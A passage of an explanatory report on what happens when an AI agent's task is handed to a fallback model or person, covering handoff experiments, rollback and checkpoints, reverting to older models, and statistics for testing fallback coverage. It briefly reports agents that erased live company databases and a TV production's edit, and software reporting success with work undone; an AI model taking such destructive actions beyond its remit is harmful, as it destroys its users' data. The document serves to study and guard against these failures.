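| Sent an email | Send a correction | A recipient who has already acted on the first email |
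| Published a password | Replace the password | Data an intruder copied in the meantime |

### When a weaker model takes over

If a company's best model is unavailable or switched off, a weaker one may have to finish its tasks. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, tested such handoffs on 500 issues from real software projects, each with tests that show whether a fix works. The stronger models were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the weaker ones were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

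The researchers swapped the models at seven preset points, the latest of which was the median length of the first model's runs on tasks of similar difficulty. The successor always received the edited files. Depending on the condition, it also received the full record of the first model's reasoning, commands and results, a summary of that record, or neither. The experiment took 58,000 runs.

| Share of tasks solved | Claude pair | GPT pair |
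|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Weaker model continues from the files only | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| Weaker model continues with the full record | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Stronger model alone | 75.8% | 85.8% |

With the full record, the weaker model closed about half the gap to the stronger one in the Claude pair and nearly four-fifths in the GPT pair. With only the files, it closed about a quarter of the gap in the Claude pair and about half in the GPT pair. It also took 1.6 to 2 times as many steps with only the files as with a summary, probably because it had to rediscover what the stronger model had already learned.

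These results apply better to planned handovers than to emergencies, because Ganz and colleagues fixed the switch points in advance instead of switching when the first model was in trouble. A model that stops because it is stuck passes on a harder task, and perhaps bad edits too. A model that a monitor has caught misbehaving may leave files and notes that its successor shouldn't trust at all. Fallbacks could recover far fewer of these cases than the figures suggest.

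### When a stronger model comes to the rescue

Users can also start with a cheap model and call in a better one when it struggles. In the same experiment, a stronger model that inherited a weaker one's files and full record recovered less than half of the gap. In the Claude pair it solved 69.2% of tasks, compared with 60.7% for the weaker model alone and 79.2% for the stronger model alone. The GPT figures were 67.5%, 58.7% and 83.7%. (The results for each model alone differ from those in the table because the researchers counted only tasks that the first model had not finished by the switch.)

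Here the stronger model solved fewer tasks with the record than without it. Without the record, it solved 72.4% of tasks in the Claude pair and 79.7% in the GPT pair. A weaker model seems to benefit from a stronger one's reasoning, while a stronger model may repeat the weaker one's mistakes.

Discarding everything and starting again was better still. The stronger Claude model would solve its usual 79.2% of tasks at $0.90 each, including the cost of the abandoned work, compared with $1.61 for continuing with the full record. For the GPT pair, restarting solved more tasks but cost more, at $0.51 per task compared with $0.36. Restarting is possible here because engineers can return a software project to its original files, but in the invoice example it would cause a second payment.

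How well a rescue works also depends on the task. Ganz and colleagues ran a smaller test in which the user's requirements arrived a few at a time. The stronger Claude model closed 86% of the gap when it took over, partly because it was the first model given the complete requirements. On questions that required web searches, the stronger GPT model closed 96% of the gap, perhaps because a search leaves useful findings and no half-edited files.

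### What the successor has to rediscover

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a Qwen model on 75 software tasks at up to three points: after its first edit to the program, its first test result, and its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 intermediate states. Three other models tried to finish the task from each state under four conditions: with the files alone, the full log, free-form notes or structured notes.

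In 61 of the 181 states, the program already passed its tests, and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. The 110 states that still needed work are a better test of recovery. Working from the files alone, the three successors finished 13.6% to 23.6% of these (15 to 26 tasks). With the kind of record that helped most, they finished 23.6% to 28.2%. Across all 181 states, they succeeded in 34% to 46% from the files alone, so looking only at the overall rate would lead readers to overestimate how often the successors could complete unfinished work.

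The interrupted work may not have caused the low completion rates. Every condition began from the interrupted files, so the comparison doesn't show how many of these tasks the successors could have solved from a clean start.

The records reduced effort more than they reduced failures. With the full log, the median number of actions and results fell by 57% to 59%. The log was especially useful after a failed test, because the files don't show which test failed or what the latest edit was meant to fix. In those states, records raised the success rate by up to 12.9 percentage points for one successor and 19.4 for another, but there were only 31 such states.

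### Inheriting a failed attempt

*SWE-Residual* (2026) retested three agents on tasks they had completed from untouched files, this time with the remains of earlier work in place. They failed 62% to 81% of the time, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. This probably overstates the harm from the leftover work, because agents don't succeed consistently and would also have failed some of these tasks on a second clean attempt.

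In an older test, Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), a weak model attempted command-line tasks, and five stronger models then tried to finish its failed runs from where it had stopped. They succeeded 11.2% of the time on average, compared with 26.3% on the original tasks from a clean start. Part of the drop may reflect selection, since the recovery test included only tasks the weak model had failed.

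In Letta's test, the models did best with no history of the failed run, worse with a summary, and worst with the full history. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, the full log often helped most. The histories differed in quality, since Letta's came from a weaker model that had always failed, while many of the Qwen runs in the other experiment were going well. A company that wants to reuse an agent's log therefore needs some idea of whether the agent was on the right track, and it may not know this when the agent has just broken down.

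*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a way to keep the useful part of a run that is likely to fail. When a monitor predicts failure, the software stops the agent and looks for the last edits that seem complete, leaving out any that the stop interrupted. A fresh run of the same model can build on those edits or start from scratch. This worked better than an ordinary restart. The researchers avoided passing on a written summary because a new run that received one tended to stick to the old run's ideas.

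In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) isolated this problem of misleading reasoning. They tested 15 models whose weights anyone can download. On questions a model had already answered correctly, they cut off its written reasoning partway, inserted a passage of its reasoning about a different question, and let it continue. On maths questions that all 15 could reliably solve without the interruption, the models still averaged 74.9% correct. On coding questions, they averaged 59.1%.

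A model's benchmark scores were a poor guide to its ability to recover. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average on the maths benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time. But the inserted passages were about a different question, so they should have been fairly easy to recognise as irrelevant. A real predecessor's mistakes concern the same task and may be harder to spot.

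Li and Goyal also tested whether models could build on good reasoning. They gave models the correct beginning of a stronger model's solution to maths problems that those models almost never solved alone. On a set of problems that was hard for all the models tested, none solved more than 9.2%. A weaker fallback may therefore complete the routine part of a stronger model's task but fail if the hard part remains.

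### Why a short note loses so much

Agents on long jobs often pass on a short summary because the full record is too long to read. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured what such summaries lose. Liu built 56 small text-based puzzles with hidden rules. In one, the player has to discover that two of four lamps show how to set two dials. A model given no information about the rules nearly always failed, while a model given a 300-character statement of them nearly always succeeded.

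In one arrangement, a single agent played each puzzle eight times and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. The starting position changed every time, so a note was useful only if it described the rules. All six models in the study learned less through notes than through memory. After eight attempts, the agents passing notes had reached the level the single agent reached after two and a half to four attempts.

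Further arrangements located the loss. On the ten puzzles where notes cost the model GPT-6.1 Sol most, it scored as follows in the later attempts:

| What the next agent received | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| Note of the same length, based on all earlier attempts | 3.47 |
| Full record of all earlier attempts | 4.29 |

The single agent that remembered everything scored 4.24, so changing the agent did not by itself lower the score. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. An agent that sees a lamp flicker once may not know that the flicker matters, so it leaves it out of the note, and the next agent can't connect it with its own observations. Asking for more careful or better organised notes hardly helped. Across all 56 puzzles the effect was smaller, with notes based on the full record raising the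 score from 3.77 to 4.16.

Liu recommends storing the raw record and writing every new summary from it, which seems at odds with the finding that full records misled stronger models. One difference is that Liu's records contained only what the agents did and saw, whereas Ganz and colleagues also passed on the first model's reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, because Letta's histories consisted of commands and their results and also did harm. Until researchers test this directly, it is probably safest to keep the record where the successor can consult it and to tell the successor to check any conclusions.

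### Listing what is done and what remains

For tasks with payments or bookings, the successor also needs a list of the steps that must not be repeated. Deng and colleagues built a procedure in which the software first lists what is settled and what remains, using the request, the log and the receipts from each tool, and then asks the successor for a plan. In the invoice example, the payment is settled and the receipt still has to be sent.

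The successor then writes a plan for all the remaining steps, trying them on a copy of the system if one is available. A checker compares the plan with the list and rejects it if it would repeat the payment or leave out the receipt. The successor can act on the real system only after the plan passes this check. The software counts a step as done when the real system confirms it, because a step that worked on the copy may still fail on the real one.

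Deng and colleagues tested the procedure on five sets of tasks, including customer service for a shop and an airline. GPT-5.4-mini began each task, and GPT-5.5 could take over after some choices or actions had become fixed. When GPT-5.5 simply took over, the pair completed 58.9% of tasks, barely more than the 58.5% GPT-5.4-mini completed alone. The completion rate rose to 62.1% when GPT-5.5 was given the list, 65.4% when it wrote a full plan, and 70.8% when the plan was checked before any live action. GPT-5.5 completed 69.6% when it did every task itself from the start.

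However, the list can be wrong. In an audit, it included 62 of the 68 lasting changes that the tasks required. The checks blocked four of the six cases with omissions, but in the other two the software reported success with work still undone. If a live step fails, the procedure also stops without reversing the earlier steps, and a new attempt has to start by working out the new state.

### Engineers who take over agents' code

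When the models can't finish, the task goes to an engineer, who may never have seen the code. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, studied an easier case, in which people extend code they asked an agent to write. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their files, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

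The agent's users produced a more accurate first version in less time, but they did much worse on questions about how their own code worked. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent's users did slightly better at this because they started from better code, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version.

Closer review may help. The seven students who approved the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through by typing their next request. These groups are tiny, and the first group also knew more about web programming beforehand. An engineer who takes over an agent's task may have more experience than these students but hasn't watched the agent work, and may be out of practice at programming without AI.

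Finished code seems to pass between people more easily. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. One group added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. New participants then developed the results further without AI. There was no consistent difference between code written with the assistant and code written without it. But people had worked alongside the assistant and completed the feature, so this is weak evidence about code that an agent abandoned halfway.

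People already do most of the later work on agents' code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) examined 1,543 saved changes to AI-generated files and attributed 83% of them to human developers. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) put the human share at 87.7% of 2,070 such changes, or 83.7% if changes that credit an agent as co-author count as the agent's. The true share may be lower, because developers can use AI without recording it. These counts also don't show how long the changes took or how often people gave up and rewrote the code.

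None of these studies gives engineers a task that an agent has left unfinished. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested how well agents build on one another's code but left out human successors because including them would have required recruiting many developers. Repeating KC and Budathoki's experiment with engineers as the successors would fill this gap. It could also show whether the full log, which saved models so much effort, helps a person who would need hours to read it.

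### Checkpoints, transactions and rollback

If nobody can continue from the state the agent left, the software can return to a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of an earlier state. To make one, the software waits until the agent is between actions, then saves the files, the running programs and the agent's conversation together. After a failure, it discards the current state, loads all three, and lets the agent continue from there.

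The restored files, running programs and conversation must all come from the same moment. If the software restored the files but kept the later conversation, the agent would continue as if its lost edits were still there. *Belayer* therefore treats a checkpoint as usable only once it has captured both the files and the running programs, and it restores the conversation to the same point. It can restore everything that matters because it runs agents in a closed environment, where they can't change outside systems.

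A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Two-phase commit is one way to do this across several systems. A coordinator has each system prepare its change and guarantee that it can complete it. If every system does so, the coordinator has them all complete their changes; otherwise, it cancels them all. This works well between databases that one company controls, but the company can't make an airline or a customer's email provider take part.

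*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes an alternative called a saga, in which engineers divide the job into small transactions and give each one a compensating action. If an agent books a flight, then a hotel, and then fails to hire a car, the software cancels the bookings in reverse order. The paper applies this idea to agents by finding a compensating operation for each tool they use. STRATUS, a system described in *POLAR* (2026), records the steps an agent has taken so that a separate agent can undo them.

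Compensation can fail too, and the hotel may charge for the cancellation. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) describes software that instead delays outside effects until it has checked the whole task. An agent can prepare an email and a payment, but the software holds both until the task passes the checks. If the task fails them, the software discards the email and payment before anyone outside sees them. This is difficult when a later step depends on a real reply. For example, an agent can't put a booking reference in an email before it has made the booking.

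### Where rollback stops working

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists three limits on rollback: some effects have no compensating action, checkpoints take time and storage, and several agents may be changing the same system at once. Suppose one agent lowers a price from $100 to $90, and a second agent then lowers it to $85 for a sale. If the software undoes the first agent's change by restoring the $100 price, it also erases the second agent's change.

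Restarting from a checkpoint can also repeat actions that the checkpoint doesn't cover. If an agent pays an invoice and crashes before the next checkpoint, the restored agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. To prevent this, engineers commonly attach a unique number to each payment so that the payment service can detect a repeated request. The agent has to reuse that number after the restart, so the software must store it somewhere that the rollback won't erase.

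Such protections are still rare in research on long-running agents. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined included any way to roll back.

People may have little time to intervene when an agent damages live data. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds. OpenAI's central stop would have been too slow, since it takes up to 35 seconds after someone decides to use it. Only blocking the command beforehand or restoring a backup can help in such a case.

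A backup may recover only part of the loss. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The developer had given the agent unrestricted access, and the backups restored only some of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a television production's server that erased the finished edit of a season weeks before its release, wiping out months of work.

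How much a backup saves depends on its age. If a shop copies its database once a day, a failure at a random moment destroys 12 hours of records on average. Restoring the copy also creates a new intermediate state, in which the database lacks the orders placed since the copy was made, but customers have paid for them and the warehouse may have shipped some. Staff then have to rebuild the missing records from bank statements and delivery notes. The backup must also be out of the agent's reach. If the agent's password lets it delete both the database and its copies, one mistaken command can destroy them all, which is a common-cause failure.

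### Going back to an older model

A company that finds a fault in a new model can switch its service back to the previous one. This may take only minutes if the old model is still available. A company that rents its models depends on the provider to keep the old one running, while a company that has downloaded a model can store it.

Going back to an older model doesn't restore the rest of the service. Suppose an insurer has used a new model to handle claims for six months. Its engineers have rewritten the instructions to suit the new model and replaced several tools, and the model has written thousands of case notes, some longer than the old model can read at once. The old model worked well in this service before, but it has never worked with these notes or tools.

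Even settings may not carry over from one model to another. Toloka's *gpt 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, a company blog post about testing agents, reports that the highest reasoning setting improved results for GPT-5.6 Terra but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. Toloka advises companies to run their own tasks on both the old and new models when upgrading, and to check what each leaves in the system for duplicates, extra records and values that have changed back. The same checks make sense before returning to an older model, which testers can also start from saved states left by the newer one.

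People's habits also change after an upgrade. Suppose the old model completed 70% of the requests it received. Since the upgrade, half of the requests staff send are harder ones, and the old model can complete only 30% of those. After a switch back, it would complete 50% of all requests (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30%). Staff who are used to the new model may also check the results less carefully than before.

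The company must decide separately whether to let the older model continue tasks in progress, restart them, or give them to people. In the Claude results from Ganz and colleagues, the weaker model was also the older one, and it did better with the newer model's record than with the files alone. But if the company is switching back because the newer model's work was faulty, that record may mislead the older model, and restarting is safer for any task that has had no outside effects.

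Engineers can prepare to return to an older version by changing data in stages. If the new version of a service needs a customer's name in two fields instead of one, the software can fill both the old field and the new ones until the company is sure that it won't go back. Engineers can also keep the older model running on a small share of real requests, as Gabrielson recommends for backups in general. If it handles a random 2% of them, staff will see within days when there is a new tool or a new kind of request that it can't handle. This lowers quality somewhat on those requests, and it doesn't show whether the company could get enough computing power to run the older model for everyone at once.

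## How to test what a fallback covers

A company that gives its older model 2% of new requests learns how well the model does whole tasks, but not whether it can finish tasks that a newer model left half done. To find that out, testers have to start the fallback from the states it would inherit and weight the results for each kind of state by how often it arises.

### The coverage formula

Fallback coverage is the probability of recovery, averaged over the handbacks that arise in use:

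coverage = Σ p(s) × r(s)

Here p(s) is the share of handbacks that leave the system in state s, r(s) is the probability that the fallback recovers from s, and Σ is the sum over all states. The state includes the time left and the other work waiting, so r(s) can be high on a quiet morning and low during a surge. If engineers have calculated a machine's recoverable set, r(s) is 1 for every state in it.

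Here is an invented example, in which a second model takes over from an AI agent:

| What the agent left | Share of handbacks | Chance of recovery | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 50% | 98% | 49% |
| Some files changed | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| A payment sent | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | | 85% |

A tester who gave this fallback only fresh tasks would measure about 98%, because a fresh task resembles a handback in which nothing has changed. The test would miss the other half of the handbacks, in which something has changed. Even the 98% could be too high, because ordinary fresh tasks may be easier than the ones an AI hands back, as the selection effect predicts.

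If testers draw states at random from real handbacks, they don't need to know p(s), or how often each state arises. The sample already roughly reflects those frequencies, so the share of sampled states that the fallback recovers is a direct estimate of coverage. If testers choose states any other way, they have to weight the results by how often each kind of state arises.

### Starting the fallback from saved states

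Testers first record the AI's runs, in service or in a trial with the same mix of tasks. The record has to contain everything the fallback would see and everything needed to rebuild the situation later, such as files, database entries and sent messages. It should include successful runs, because an outage or a stop order can interrupt a run that was going well.

Testers then save states from those runs, including the state whenever the AI asks for help. Forced stops can come at any time, so for those they pick random moments instead of set events such as the first edit, as KC and Budathoki did. Near failures are worth saving too. If a robot almost drops a glass and catches it, the moment before the catch is a dangerous state that a fallback might have to take over, and testers can study it without waiting for a glass to break.

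To rebuild a state, software testers can restore a saved copy or repeat the recorded actions up to the chosen point, as *Lost in Recovery* (2026) does for agents that operate a computer. Repeating actions can go wrong if, for example, a web page has changed since the recording. As a check, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) requires a replay of the complete run to reproduce the original score.

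The fallback then starts from each state with the time, information and workload it would have in service. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested how much the information matters. They saved 129 states in which an agent had just made a mistake, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line, and had 12 models continue from them. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with repair instructions. Telling the models that there had been a mistake, or which action it was, made almost no difference for most of them. Testers will therefore overestimate coverage if they supply repair instructions that nobody would have time to write in service.

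Testers have to check whether the fallback repaired the damage as well as whether it completed the task. In one of the three task sets that Dokme and colleagues used, models completed the task in 84 runs, but the original mistake remained at the end of 40 of them. In some cases the customer had still paid twice. Some models also fixed a mistake and later undid the fix, so testers should score the final state. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording where the recovery started and whether its actions were authorized, because a final score can't show that the fallback threw away good work or resumed from a rejected version.

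Lastly, testers group the failures by cause. Knowing beforehand which states can be repaired helps with this. Dokme and colleagues found a working repair for 57 of their 129 states, proved that 15 had none, and couldn't determine whether the other 57 were repairable. No model repaired 12 of the states known to be repairable. Testers can diagnose such failures by repeating the trial with one condition changed. If the fallback succeeds with ten more minutes, the time limit was too short, and if it succeeds with a fuller log, it lacked information. A person who has already seen the case can't repeat it fairly, so a colleague has to do the second trial.

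*SecondChance* balanced the kinds of mistake in its sample, but in service some kinds are far more common than others. Its recovery rates therefore don't measure the share of cases a fallback would cover in service.

### A stronger model restarted from four points

In *TACIT-SWITCH*, Lei and Huang (2026) had a stronger model take over from several points in the same run. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted household tasks in a text-based simulation, with at most 50 actions for each. In one task, it had to put a clean ladle on a dining table, but it kept picking the ladle up and putting it down without washing it. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, took over after nine actions and finished in six more.

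For the main comparison, the researchers took 34 tasks that the small model had failed and the larger one had solved from the beginning. A third model read both runs and marked the point where a handover first seemed useful and recovery still seemed possible. The larger model then took over at that point and at three others:

| Point of takeover | Tasks solved, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| 6 actions before the mark | 20 |
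| 3 actions before | 23 |
| At the mark | 21 |
| 3 actions after | 18 |

The larger model had solved all 34 tasks from a clean start, but solved only 53% to 68% of them from the small model's states. Some of this drop is due to selection, because Lei and Huang chose tasks that the larger model had solved once, and it doesn't solve the same tasks every time. On another 100 tasks, three runs of the same model solved 60, 58 and 64, and their results differed on 26. A second clean start on the 34 tasks would have shown how much of the drop came from the small model's states.

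The differences among the four points could be due to chance. In a larger group of 75 tasks, the model solved 56 when it took over three actions early, 52 at the mark and 47 three actions late. Late takeovers may do worse because the state has deteriorated or because fewer of the 50 actions remain.

Testing a fallback from a clean start can also underestimate it. Of 65 tasks that both models had failed from the beginning, the larger model solved 12 when it took over after the small model had taken 16 actions, presumably because the small model had done something useful by then.

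These groups of tasks are too selective to give the coverage, but another of Lei and Huang's results gives a range for it. When their software controlled the timing of handovers, it handed over 254 of 274 tasks, and the two models together solved 159. The small model can have solved at most the 20 tasks it kept, so the larger one finished between 139 and 159 of the 254, a coverage of 55% to 63%. From a clean start, the larger model solved 59% of the 274 tasks. For this pair of models, a test from clean starts would therefore have given roughly the right overall figure, though it was wrong about many individual tasks.

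### How many trials are enough

If testers draw handbacks at random and independently, each trial succeeds with a probability equal to the coverage, C. The chance that all of n trials succeed is Cⁿ. To claim coverage of at least 95% with 95% confidence, testers need so many trials that a fallback with coverage of only 95% would get through them all no more than 5% of the time:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

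They therefore need 59 trials without a failure. To claim 99%, they replace 0.95 with 0.99, which gives 298.1, so they need 299. Dividing 3 by the failure rate they are willing to accept gives nearly the same answers. If some trials fail, the same claim takes more of them:

| Failures | Trials needed to claim 95% | Trials needed to claim 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

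A good fallback can easily fail the 59-trial test. One with a true coverage of 98% has only a 30% chance of finishing without a failure. Testers who expect a failure or two should plan a larger test that allows for them. They must set the number of trials and allowed failures in advance, because almost any fallback would eventually pass if testers could keep repeating the test.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and states saved from the same run often aren't. Suppose testers save ten states from each of six runs and the fallback recovers all 60. If the states from one run always succeed or fail together, the testers really have six results, which support a claim of only 61% coverage. For partial dependence, a common approximation is

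effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of states per run and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 to 1. With a correlation of 0.5, the 60 trials are worth about 11 and support a claim of 76%. A test without failures contains no information about ρ, so it is safer to use one state per run. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) applies the same caution to repeated trials. It reports 864 attempts at recovery from 12 saved states, and its main analysis treats them as 12 units.

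Running more trials doesn't test a fallback in conditions that are missing from the sample. For example, if a delivery robot's backup recovers 299 handbacks in summer, we still don't know whether it can recover one on ice.

### Rare states that do the most harm

If one handback in a hundred is dangerous, a random sample of 59 has a 55% chance of including none. A fallback that failed every dangerous handback could still have 99% coverage. Testers should therefore sample dangerous kinds of handback separately, in larger numbers than a random sample would include, and report a recovery rate for each kind.

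They can also weight failures by the harm they do:

expected loss per handback = Σ p(s) × (1 − r(s)) × h(s)

Here h(s) is the harm that follows if the fallback fails from state s. This helps decide which failures to fix first when the harm is lost money or delay. It works less well for deaths and injuries, because the result depends on what value someone puts on them. For those, a minimum recovery rate for each dangerous kind of state is clearer.

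Random sampling finds bad states slowly, so testers also search for them. They take a state the fallback barely recovers from and make it slightly worse, for instance by removing a sensor, shortening the time budget or adding two more handbacks to the queue. In a simulation, software can try thousands of such changes and keep the worst.

Another test is to move the handback later in a run until recovery becomes impossible. Dokme and colleagues analysed 30 runs this way. In nine, they could identify exactly when repair became impossible, and each time it was at the mistaken action itself. A faster fallback would not have helped in these runs, so the only remedy was to prevent the action. In 14 others, the mistake could still be repaired at the end of the run.

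States found by searching don't belong in the coverage estimate, because testers picked them for being dangerous. Testers can check the records to estimate how often each one arises in use.

### Comparing the time available with the time required

If a fire at a nuclear power plant damages a valve's cables, operators may have to walk to the valve and turn it by hand. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2007, explains how to check whether they can do this in time.

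Engineers first calculate the time available, from the first sign that someone must act until harm occurs. A crew then carries out the action while being timed. The time required includes noticing the sign, working out what it means, collecting tools, walking to the valve, turning it and checking that it has worked. If the crew finishes within the time available, the action is feasible. It counts as reliable only if different crews can do it repeatedly under varying conditions, so a crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown only that the action is feasible.

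A real fire is usually harder than a demonstration because the crew may meet smoke, a stiff handwheel or a broken radio, so the plan needs spare time. A panel of experts suggested that the time available should be at least twice the time the demonstration took. If 30 minutes are available, the crew would have to finish the demonstration within 15 minutes, so a crew that takes 17 would fail. The NRC gives the doubling as an example and does not require it.

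The NRC also warns against making the demonstration artificially easy. The crew should be a random selection, not only people who have just been trained. Tools should be in their usual places, and people should start from wherever they normally work. The operators must not be members of the fire brigade responding to the same fire, since they can't do both jobs at once.

Later guidance from NRC (2016) covers the approval of manual actions more generally. An independent team checks the initial time estimate, using at least two methods if the margin is small, for example under 30 minutes. Every crew at an operating plant then performs the action on a realistic simulator, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. If people can't meet the requirement, the guidance suggests considering automation. A car driver with ten seconds to take over has far less than a 30-minute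 margin.

Crews vary, so engineers also estimate how often one will be too slow. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* gives a formula for the chance that a crew doesn't respond in time:

P = 1 − Φ(ln(T / T½) / σ)

T is the time left for noticing and deciding after subtracting the time for the physical work. T½ is the time within which half of crews respond, σ measures how much response times vary between crews, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that response times follow the same long-tailed distribution as the drivers' takeover times in the earlier example. Suppose 20 minutes are available, the physical work takes 8, half of crews respond within 4, and σ is 0.7. Then T is 12 minutes and about 6% of crews are too slow. If smoke makes the work take 12 minutes, T falls to 8 and the share rises to about 16%.

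### Drills and people who know they are being tested

Volunteers in an experiment are awake, have read the instructions and expect something to go wrong. This can make the results better than they would be in real use, as with the pilots who faced familiar emergencies. Measured response times can also be too long if volunteers take their time because they are in no danger.

An unannounced drill can reveal problems that a scheduled test would miss, such as an expired password or an on-call engineer who lives an hour away. Staff know that drills take place but not when. A manager switches the AI off on an ordinary afternoon, or sends a realistic false alarm, and measures how long it takes someone to act correctly. An observer has to be ready to switch the AI back on, and a drill must never create the danger it is meant to prepare people for. If a slow response could injure someone, the drill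 should use a simulated system.

Drills yield few results, and each one gives people practice. When a handback will be rare in service, each person's first attempt is therefore the best guide to how well people will handle it.

Simulators allow many more trials, including dangerous ones, but they leave out some of what makes real handbacks difficult, such as heat, fear or a shaking aircraft. Testers can estimate the difference by running some of the same harmless states in both simulators and drills. If staff take 40% longer in the drills, testers can lengthen the simulator times for the dangerous states by at least that much.

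### Failover exercises and fault injection

In a failover exercise, engineers switch off the main software system and check whether the standby takes over. They usually start with a small share of real traffic at a quiet hour and work up to a busy one, because a standby that handles light traffic may still fail under a heavy load. They also practise switching back, which can fail too.

An exercise finds only the problems that can result from the kind of failure it stages. If NATS had cut the power to its main flight-plan computer, the backup would probably have taken over and passed the test. The 2023 failure came from the data, so engineers could have found it only by sending both computers a flight plan with the duplicate code.

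Fault injection means deliberately causing a specific error to see how a system responds. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) injected a fault in which a service completes an agent's request but the confirmation gets lost. An agent that has ordered a bank transfer, for example, can't tell whether the money has been sent. The researchers ran each task twice with the same random seed, once with the fault and once without, to distinguish agents that couldn't do the task from agents that couldn't recover from the fault.

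In the main study, two small Llama models completed 83.5% of tasks without the fault. When the researchers added the fault to those completed tasks, the models succeeded 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply tried again repeated the action by mistake in 53.3% of trials. Attaching a unique number to each request prevented this on the three tasks where the receiving service checked the number, and the agents recovered every time. On five other tasks, the receiving service did not block repeats, and every trial produced a duplicate despite the number.

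Trying again was harmless if the fault struck before the service had changed anything, but if it struck halfway through a change, neither trying again nor the unique numbers worked on the tasks that Sah and colleagues tested. Because they had only 12 tasks, the overall benefit of the numbers could have been anywhere from nothing to 24 percentage points, even though each method had 960 pairs of runs.

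Injected faults tend to show up as an error message or a missing reply, but Dokme and colleagues point out that an agent's own mistakes often don't. For example, the agent that turned on roaming for the wrong phone line received a message that the change had succeeded. Testers therefore need saved states from real runs as well as injected faults.

Testers should also record how much work each recovery lost and how long it took. *Always-On Agents* found 27 works that included a way to roll back, and reports that none of them gave these figures or even the recovery success rate.

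### When the results expire

Coverage can fall even when the fallback works as well as before. In the example at the beginning, suppose a new model finishes most of the tasks that used to be handed back with nothing changed. Of the remaining handbacks, 20% have nothing changed, 50% have changed files and 30% have a payment sent. The fallback is as likely as before to recover each kind, but its coverage falls from 85% to 72%. If only the mix has changed, testers can keep their old results for each kind and recalculate coverage with the new shares.

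Other changes affect the recovery rates themselves, so testers need to run new trials. A new model may leave files in an order nobody has seen before, and a new kind of task brings states that were never in the sample. When experienced staff leave, their results no longer describe the team. A larger fleet can overwhelm the same number of assistants, even if each handback is as easy as before. If a system influences when it hands back, its past handbacks may not represent future ones.

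Nuclear plants deal with this by monitoring. The operator must keep checking that crews can still perform the approved actions and that changes to the plant haven't undermined them, though the NRC doesn't expect a plant to repeat its full validation periodically. The American Nuclear Society's standard, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers tracking the required times as well as calculating them.

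### A test plan for an online shop

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to change orders and handle refunds. The agent hands back about 100 cases a day to a team of eight people. The shop counts a case as recovered if the customer gets the right refund exactly once and the order record is correct within 30 minutes.

The shop records 2,500 handbacks over 25 days of work. In 2,000 of them the agent had changed nothing, in 450 it had changed part of an order, and in 50 it had sent a wrong refund. Testers draw 100 cases at random from the largest group and 150 from the next, and take all 50 wrong refunds. They rebuild each selected case in a copy of the shop's systems that can't send real money.

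The staff work through the 300 cases during ordinary shifts, with practice enquiries arriving at the usual rate. Testers assign the cases at random, but never to someone who handled the original. At six minutes each, the cases take 30 hours in total, or just under four hours per person. The invented results are:

| What the agent left | Share of handbacks | Recovered | Loss from a failure | Expected loss per handback |
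|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 80% | 98 of 100 | $5 | $0.08 |
| Order partly changed | 18% | 135 of 150 | $60 | $1.08 |
| Wrong refund sent | 2% | 35 of 50 | $2,000 | $12.00 |

Coverage is 0.80 × 98% + 0.18 × 90% + 0.02 × 70%, or about 96%. If the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94% to 98%. But more than 90% of the expected loss comes from the wrong refunds, so the shop starts with those.

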